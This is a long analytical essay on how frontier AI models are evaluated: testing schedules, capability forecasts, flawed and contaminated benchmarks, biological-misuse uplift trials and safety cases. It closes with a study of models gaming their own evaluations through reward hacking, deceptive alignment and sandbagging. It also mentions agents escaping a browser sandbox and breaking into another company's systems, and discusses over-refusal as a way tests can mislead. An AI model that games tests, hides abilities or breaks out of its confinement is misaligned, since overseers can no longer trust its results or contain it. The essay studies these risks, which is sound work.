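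GPT-3's addition gives a rough historical check on testing after each fourfold increase in training computation. The version with 13 billion weights took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, and the full model took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, thirteen times as many. A fourfold schedule would have required a test in between, at about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup>. OpenAI trained no version of that size, so nobody knows what such a test would have found, and some of the apparent suddenness comes from having so few points on the graph. The smaller version's 8% would have fallen just short of the 10% success rate at which Anthropic's policy counted a task as passed, so any warning before the full model would have had to come from the intermediate test.

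Testing a model partway through training is also harder than testing a finished one. Anthropic acknowledged that an unfinished model might lack abilities that later fine-tuning would bring out, and that performance might not rise in step with computation during training. It promised some fine-tuning before these tests and expected the buffer to cover any remaining gap.

Under the policy, if a test showed that a model had already passed the next danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would meet to consider deleting them. Anthropic would make a non-binding internal forecast of each model's abilities before training. The company suggested that more dangerous levels might need a test at every twofold increase. With a sixfold gap, that would leave at least a threefold margin at the first warning, twice the margin under the fourfold schedule.

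### Forecasts that ran too slow

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from time horizons, a measure of general progress based on the length of tasks models can complete, reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Because the measure combines results from over a hundred tasks, it changes much more smoothly than success on any single task.

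METR estimated early on that the horizon at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 it revised the measure by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The revised data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 131 days if the trend began in 2023.

METR's January table gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, a time horizon of 320 minutes. Assuming a doubling every seven months from the first figure, the forecast for Opus 4.5 would have been about 146 minutes. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but a 20% cut would still leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, well above the forecast.

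Britain's AISI had a similar experience with cyberattack skills. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

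AISI had not offered its curve as a prediction, and it listed several weaknesses. It had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. AISI had checked whether its February figure depended on any one model, and leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check guards against one odd past result, but it can't show whether the next model will resemble the earlier ones.

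If a developer tests every three months, the horizon would grow by a little over half between tests at AISI's February rate, and would double given METR's 89-day doubling time. A buffer based on the older estimates would have been too small in both cases. Even an accurate trend would not have predicted when a model would gain a particular ability, such as completing "Cooling Tower". AISI published its results for the two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, so a three-month schedule alone would not have required a test of the second.

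## Whether the tests measured what they claimed to measure

Developers can test a model at the right moment, draw out its best performance, and still measure something other than the ability they meant to test. A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and it has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for properties such as personality, which testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers. The same is true of a model's skill in biology and its willingness to deceive.

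### A test with one right answer

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on tasks that included identifying prime numbers. The June version did far worse on this task, and many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% every time, so the test could be perfectly reliable without measuring arithmetic ability.

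Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 numbers that were not prime, leaving out any with a factor below 30. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. The models' guess had changed, but the two critics thought none of the versions could do the task.

Chen and colleagues revised the study that October, using 500 primes and 500 other numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. But about two-thirds of the non-primes in that range are even or end in 5. A program that spotted those and called everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. The score alone can't show whether GPT-4 worked that way, because it depends on which numbers the testers chose. In the eight answers that Chen and colleagues picked at random and read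 closely, GPT-4's reasoning was mostly sound, although in another answer it claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

A test can also measure the right thing but give unreliable results. The ARC Evals pilot had realistic tasks, but testers made only one attempt at each, so a second run might have given a different result. Testers can fix this by running more attempts. If a test measures the wrong thing, more attempts make its results more precise but don't correct what it measures.

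### Questions the model had already seen

A model may do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) gave an unusually clear example from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. The researcher Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from around that time. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Given only the title of an older problem, it could produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

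OpenAI's published Codeforces score was poor because OpenAI had used recent problems. For other exams, it checked for contamination by searching the training text for three random 50-character passages from each question. This method would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI was unlikely to have avoided contamination, but they couldn't prove it because they had no clear way to sort the other exams' questions by date.

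How much memorisation matters for safety depends on the test. If a model has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, it looks more capable than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. That mistake does fairly little harm, and some of the memorised answers may be useful to a criminal anyway. Memorising the approved answers to a test of good behaviour is a bigger problem, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

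### Formatting, methods and faulty questions

MMLU, the set of exam questions, was one of the most widely used tests of 2023. On 4 October that year Anthropic listed four faults in it. Its wide use made the questions likely to appear in models' training data. Accuracy could change by about 5% if testers labelled the options (1) instead of (A), swapped round brackets for square ones, or added a space before the answer. Companies also ran the test differently, and some gave the model worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, both of which raise scores. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct or could not be answered.

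Companies could deal with differences in formatting and method by agreeing on one procedure and publishing it. Until they did, a two- or three-point lead for one company's model might reflect only differences in punctuation. Faulty questions are harder to deal with because somebody has to find them. Anthropic also tried BIG-bench, found programming errors in some of its tests, and stopped using it because it was too unwieldy.

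In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three hard problems in evaluating language models: sensitivity to wording, construct validity and contamination. Wording matters most when a test asks about a model's attitudes. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), they checked a study that had reported left-leaning answers to 62 political statements. When they asked GPT-4 for its opinion without listing options, it declined 52 times and answered directly 5 times. When they made it choose from a list, it answered directly about 80% of the time. The study had used an even more restrictive prompt, on an older model that never declined. Someone else then reversed the order in which that prompt mentioned Democrats and Republicans, and the answers mostly agreed with Republicans.

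Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that nobody had a clear definition of a chatbot's "opinion" or a consistent way to elicit one. An alignment evaluation that asks a model whether it would resist being shut down has both problems.

### From the exam to the job

OpenAI had announced GPT-4 with the claim that it scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Even without contamination, Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the score said little about legal work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

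1. A bar exam tests mainly knowledge of the law, and only a little of what lawyers do all day.
2. Examiners can still rely on it for people, because a person who has learned that much law has usually acquired other skills on the way.
3. A language model acquires its knowledge differently, by training on more text than anyone could read, so the other skills need not come with it.
4. Therefore the same score supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person.

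Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argued that a test that works for one kind of subject may fail for another. A dog, for example, would score nothing on a written intelligence test, although dogs have some intelligence. The worry about GPT-4 was the opposite, that tests gave it too high a score.

Later criticism of GPT-4's bar exam result supported the argument. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reported that the researcher Eric Martínez found GPT-4 did particularly badly, compared with practising lawyers, on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reported that GPT-4's "top 10%" ranking may have been measured against people who had already failed the exam at least once.

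In their October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor went further, claiming that such exams tell us "almost nothing" about language models. That seems too strong. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, and METR's agents completed more practical tasks with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that fails an easy exam badly is also unlikely to be able to do the job, and the inability argument relies on this. The critics had a stronger case when they objected to treating a high score as proof of professional skill.

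Bean, Kearns and colleagues have since measured how common these weaknesses are. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models, taken from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the papers defined what their tests were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and tests of alignment often targeted ill-defined properties such as "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 53% offered some evidence that their tests were valid.

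The figures are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also gave an example of how testing models on an exam written for people can mislead. The setters of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score there will not predict how it handles harder arithmetic.

### A perfect score from a model that did not answer

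Anthropic described a mistake it made with BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the company was optimistic about its progress until one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. The models weren't answering them, and Anthropic called the results "technically unbiased" but completely useless.

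A safety test that counts refusals as successes may not show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test scores 100%, but so would a model that refused every request, or one that a software fault had prevented from replying. Developers can also raise the score by training the model to refuse more often, including when a nurse asks about an overdose. Testers can guard against this by adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests is telling the two kinds apart if it refuses only 5 of 100 harmless ones, but hardly so if it refuses 90.

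A model that refuses every request is safe, but nobody would pay for it. The developer will loosen the refusals before release, so the perfect score won't apply to the version customers use.

In tests of dangerous ability, refusals make a model look incapable, as they did with gpt-oss-120b. Discarding the refusals doesn't help either. Without GPT-4's 52 refusals on the political statements, the verdict on its politics would have rested on ten answers. A report of any such test therefore needs to include how often the model answered.

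### What a flawed ranking can still show

Defenders of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions given to many models, reply that an imperfect test can still be useful for comparison. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that benchmarks stay fairly constant so that results can be compared between models and over time. If every model faces the same faulty questions, the faults largely cancel out.

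Suppose that 30% of a test's tasks are impossible because its makers made mistakes. A model that can do 90% of the sound tasks scores 63%, and one that can do 60% scores 42%. The better model still scores higher, and if scores rise each year, models are improving. But if a company has promised stronger safeguards once a model scores 75%, no model can ever reach that score, because the maximum is 70%.

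Flawed tests can still show that one model is more capable than another, or that progress is speeding up. They can also support the argument that a model is no more dangerous than one already in use, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. But they give little support to the claim that company safety policies depend on, which is that a model falls below a particular level of danger.

Even rankings are unreliable if the faults affect some models more than others. One company's model may have seen the test answers while a rival's had not, or one company may have used a more favourable prompt. Burden added that two models that both score 99% may differ greatly in ability, because the test has no questions hard enough to tell them apart.

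### What audits found in 2026

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set of 500 problems in August 2024, after three experts had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

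OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many hidden tests rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

The figure applies only to the 138 problems that were hardest for models, but it still means that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. A shortage of solvable problems may partly explain the slow progress OpenAI had noticed.

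Models had also memorized some of the material. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's model did so after being given only a problem's identification number. The questioning model had the answers and could have leaked them, but OpenAI checked the strongest cases for this. The two faults made each other worse, because when a test demands a detail that appears only in the original fix, a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage over one that is merely good at programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

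OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents working with a human researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers had identified 249. Some hidden tests were too strict, which could make a model look weaker than it was. Others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which could make a model look stronger. The best score was 80.3%, but a model that failed every broken task could have scored no more than about 70%. The leading model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory, unless the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken.

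Mathematicians had written and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test run by Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 more removed, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a second-hand summary, reported that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Defenders of flawed tests would expect this result, but it also means the old scores had understated every model's performance.

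Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was vulnerable to contamination because its problems were open to everyone, including the companies collecting training data.

Anthropic had named both contamination and faulty questions as problems in 2023. The audits showed that these were much more common than a few misprints in MMLU would suggest, even in tests that experts had checked. Hidden software tests that reject correct work are a newer form of faulty question, and some ways of finding such faults are also new. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI models to find errors that people had missed.

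Faulty questions also account for a larger share of a model's failures as it improves. Suppose that 10% of the questions in a test are broken and every model fails them. A model that scores 50% fails half the questions, and one in five of those failures comes from a broken question. A model that scores 85% fails 15%, and two in three of those failures come from broken questions. An inability argument depends on a model's failures, so it becomes less trustworthy as the model approaches the dangerous level. OpenAI acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to use.

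### The top of METR's scale

METR's time horizon has a different problem, a shortage of long tasks. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and none took more than 30 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, and if a model completes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point.

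The measure was imprecise even below the ceiling. METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in either direction, and a member of its staff had no idea whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models were somewhat more reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that, for recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% or double the 80% horizon.

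*How to game the METR plot* complained that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that a company could train on the tasks' publicly known topics, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the conclusion of exponential progress rested on six years of results and on similar trends in other data. This is the same defence of imperfect tests as before. It is convincing about the trend, but it doesn't make any single model's figure more precise.

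The name "time horizon" also encourages people to infer too much from the measure. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a follow-up study, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a four-hour horizon in software might manage only two to six minutes of that work. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work.

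Running out of hard questions was a known risk in 2023, when Anthropic urged governments to fund checks for saturated tests, on which models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. Britain's AISI had the same problem with its cyberattack tasks. METR can make its scale useful again only by adding longer tasks, and it usually sets a task's length by paying skilled people to complete it, so each of them would have to work for a month on a month-long task.

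## From a test score to a real-world catastrophe

Even a flawless test of a model's biology knowledge shows only how the model answers questions about biology. The danger also depends on who uses the model, what else that person needs, what defences exist, and how much harm would follow if they failed. Evaluators connect a score to a danger using a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm and by what steps.

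In 2023 most of the argument was about biological misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) set out the general worry. Only a few people and groups can cause large-scale harm with biology, but language models might extend that ability to many more by making existing knowledge easier to reach. In general terms, an attack has six steps:

1. Somebody decides to try to cause mass harm.
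2. That person works out a plan that could succeed.
3. The person obtains materials and equipment.
4. The person carries out the laboratory work.
5. The person releases the result in a way that infects others.
6. Public health defences fail to contain the outbreak.

A written test of a model is mostly relevant to the second step, though it may also be relevant to the fourth, since a model can suggest why an experiment went wrong. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, expected a lack of hands-on skill, materials and equipment to hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology.

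### How one unmeasured step dominates the result

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people who attempt an attack can get the materials, and that 20% of those who finish the laboratory work cause an uncontained outbreak. Suppose also that testers have measured the planning step perfectly and found that 10% of people can make a workable plan without the model and 60% can with it, but that nobody has measured the laboratory step.

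| Share who succeed at the laboratory work | Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 560 |
| 50% | 1 in 330 | 1 in 56 |

The model makes success six times as likely in every row, but the chance of success differs by a factor of 500 between the top and bottom rows. So the testers can't tell whether the model adds one successful attack in about 33,000 attempts or one in about 67. A sixfold increase sounds alarming in both cases, but only the higher rate would justify almost any precaution.

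The number of attempts matters too, and no test of a model measures how many people will try. Twice as many attempts lead to twice as many successes on average, whatever the odds at the other steps.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the same person has to get through every step. For example, five in every hundred people who try might be able to do the laboratory work. If those five are trained biologists who can already plan an attack, a model that teaches planning to the other 95 makes no difference. If they are skilled technicians who lack only a plan, the model could make a great difference. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* said that the risk depends on whom the tools help most.

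### Evidence without a comparison group

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other resources. To measure it, researchers need a group that works without the model, which the best-known studies of 2023 lacked.

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts regard as threats and described in outline how a person might acquire them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once somebody credibly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, chatbots would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They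 acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative, not a rigorous experiment, and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice to a pandemic. They attributed the second limitation more to the lack of a suitable known virus than to any weakness in the chatbots.

That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, reported on a larger exercise. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to biology graduate students, to play a terrorist who openly admits wanting the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus because people's existing immunity makes a new pandemic from it unlikely. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the normal one and one whose refusals had been removed for about $200. The normal version almost always refused, while the other nearly always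 tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information within three hours, though one came very close.

The normal version stood in for a future model with perfect safeguards, and the altered version showed what might happen to such a model once its developer published the weights. Comparing them was a sensible way to test how much the refusals mattered, but it could not show uplift, because no group used the internet alone.

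*Propaganda or Science*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published by early November 2023, made this criticism at length. 1a3orn followed up the biological evidence cited in a policy paper on open models and proposed two conditions for such evidence. It should show that the model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. The MIT exercise tested neither condition.

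Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that models make it quicker to understand a complex subject and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to do things that seem easy. They did not claim that models provide information nobody could find elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, since people constantly ask chatbots about things they could look up, but the study needed a comparison group to measure how much easier the model made the task. One co-author later agreed that a group using only a search engine would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but still expected more capable models to do so.

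1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. The company had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but might become serious within two or three years. But Anthropic published these conclusions without the data.

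In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, which was involved in both exercises, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, but said that researchers in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that if an organisation seeks new laws on the basis of secret evidence, the reasoning it does show must be above reproach, and it should pay trusted critics to work with it. Secrecy might explain why the public evidence looks weak, but it gives outsiders no reason to think the private evidence is stronger.

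### RAND and OpenAI compare models with the internet

A study by RAND, an American research organisation, did include an internet-only comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers. According to Walsh (2024), 15 teams of three each planned an attack for one of four scenarios. All had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks.

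No team produced a workable plan, and DailyAI reported that the plans made with a chatbot were slightly less viable than the others. RAND concluded that existing models did not measurably change the risk of an attack, but Mouton cautioned that future models might.

The RAND study had few teams, so one unusually weak or strong team could hide the effect of a chatbot. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post that shared the result, noted the researchers' warning that their method was sensitive to who was in each team. Walsh thought it was an overstatement to conclude that models did not increase the risk of an attack, because RAND had tested only planning. A model that does not help with planning might still help in the laboratory.

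OpenAI tested more people but gave them less time. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described its study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse requests. Everyone completed five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

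On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons, though the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. The study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI pointed out that the usual statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, although missing a real danger would be much worse.

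OpenAI did not know what a gain of 0.88 meant for the risk of an attack. It tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as the level at which an answer became worrying. Somewhat more people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The company said nobody yet knew how much easier access to information would have to become before it was dangerous.

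OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism has still been rare, it inferred that attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because attacks would also be rare if very few people wanted to commit them.

### A trial in the laboratory

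The first large test of the laboratory step came two years later. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, as reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The participants worked without human teaching on five tasks that modelled producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

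The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought "models double the odds" and "models make no difference" were equally likely should therefore still give the first about a 40% chance after learning only that the difference was not significant.

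People with models did slightly better on other measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. From this they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

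The models sometimes recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture to them, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Practised users might have got more out of the same models, so the trial also suffers from under-elicitation, in this case by the participants.

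By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that access to models substantially improved novices' performance on work done entirely on a computer, often to the level of experts or beyond. The two studies are consistent if models help a great deal with computer work and much less with laboratory work. But gains at separate steps multiply, so if a model made a workable plan 2.5 times as likely and successful laboratory work 1.4 times as likely, an attempt would be 3.5 times as likely to succeed at both.

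Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine their separate tasks into one project, but a real attacker might have more skill and more than eight weeks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological tools and explain the results. A trial of novices typing questions to a chatbot would not measure the effect of such agents.

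Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a trial on the newest model, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejected waiting for an attack to show whether they were needed.

### Evaluating people and society as well as models

Researchers who were more concerned with everyday harms had criticised model tests on similar grounds. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the capabilities of the system by itself, its interaction with the people who use it, and its systemic impact on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, evaluators would ask whether the model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in the news media declines as a result. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarised the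 reasoning that tests of the system alone can give an early indication of harm but are not sufficient evidence of it.

A biology quiz belongs to the first layer, and the studies by OpenAI and by Hong and colleagues belong to the second. Weidinger and colleagues therefore wanted much the same thing as 1a3orn, though Weidinger and colleagues worried that tests of models missed harms and 1a3orn worried that they exaggerated them. The third layer is the hardest to use in a release decision because some effects appear only when millions of people use a system, so developers can't measure them beforehand. Developers can release a model in stages and watch what happens, but this is a poor safeguard against a single catastrophic attack.

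Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology went further. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and so nobody can vouch for it.
2. Frontier models are that complex, and people use them for a great many purposes.
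3. Harm arises from the way a model interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings.
4. Therefore no examination of the model by itself can establish that it is safe, and certifying or licensing models will not solve the problem.

He added that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, as safety engineers learned long ago. He wanted AI developers to adopt system safety methods, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to examine a whole operation, including its operators and procedures. He also feared that certification would help companies keep their products secret.

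The third premise is well supported. A model that gives a doctor a useful answer may endanger a patient who asks the same question alone. But the conclusion is too strong if it means that tests of models are worthless, since testing GPT-2 by itself was enough to show that it wasn't dangerous. Dobbe also claimed that the inherent risks of complex models have "nothing to do with" capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success in breaking out of a well-defended browser. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, both the agents' ability and the setting mattered.

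Dobbe also thought that the talk of future catastrophes at Bletchley drew attention away from documented harms and human rights violations, and that the guest list left out groups already suffering from AI systems. A biological test can be sound even if he was right. But his complaint matters when a company or government calls a model "safe" without qualification because it passed such a test, which doesn't measure whether the model discriminates against job applicants or gives bad medical advice.

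### Safety cases

Developers can try to supply the missing link between test results and acceptable risk by writing down the whole argument. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long done this in safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Limiting the argument to a given context partly answers Dobbe's objection. A safety case for a model used as a homework tutor would not cover the same model controlling a laboratory robot, and a case that relied on the developer's monitoring would fail if somebody stole the weights.

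A developer might give two arguments that its hosted model does not significantly increase the chance of a biological attack. In trials, the model gave novices little help beyond the internet, and if it did give more, filters and monitoring would stop them. Suppose each argument has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 4%. But both could be wrong for the same reason. If the developer considered only novices, and the attacker is a skilled technician who asks innocent-looking questions, the trials are irrelevant and the filters may not catch the questions. The chance that both arguments are wrong could therefore be as high as 20%.

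If the case needs all its assumptions to be true, it is weaker than any one of them. Four independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold will all hold only about 66% of the time. Setting out the argument this way doesn't make it more likely to be true, but unlike a bare test score, it lets a reviewer see which assumption to attack.

A safety case still assumes that its writers have thought of every serious threat, the first of the conditions Barnett and Thiergart doubted developers could meet. It also needs estimates for steps that nobody has measured, and those estimates can go out of date when a new model or tool appears. For the laboratory step, the best public figures come from nine people who completed the core tasks in 2025.

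OpenAI relied on safeguards to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but in its own test Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests. If an attacker could try ten different tricks, each with that chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Monitoring could stop the attacker after the first few attempts, so the safety of the release depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI detects an attack, which the refusal rate does not measure.

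## Whether a model could game its own evaluation

A refusal rate like Astra's is informative only if the model would respond to a request the same way during a test and afterwards. In 2023 some researchers worried that a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. Shevlane and colleagues included the underlying ability, situational awareness, among their nine dangerous capabilities. A model with this ability can recognise that it is a model and distinguish between being in training, under evaluation and in use.

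A model can earn a better result than it deserves in three ways, and they need different remedies:

- A developer may train the model on the test, deliberately or because the questions were in its training data. The model needn't know that tests exist, and new questions usually expose the problem.
- The model may exploit the scoring, earning marks without doing what the tester wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Testers can often correct it by reading the transcripts and repairing the test.
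- The model may behave well strategically. It has aims that its developer would reject, recognises the test, and complies until misbehaving is likely to pay. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned. New questions and better scoring don't help, because the model's answers really are good.

A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability. Researchers call this sandbagging. The low score would then be caused by the model rather than by the testers' failure to draw out the ability, as in ordinary under-elicitation.

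### Hubinger's four kinds of test

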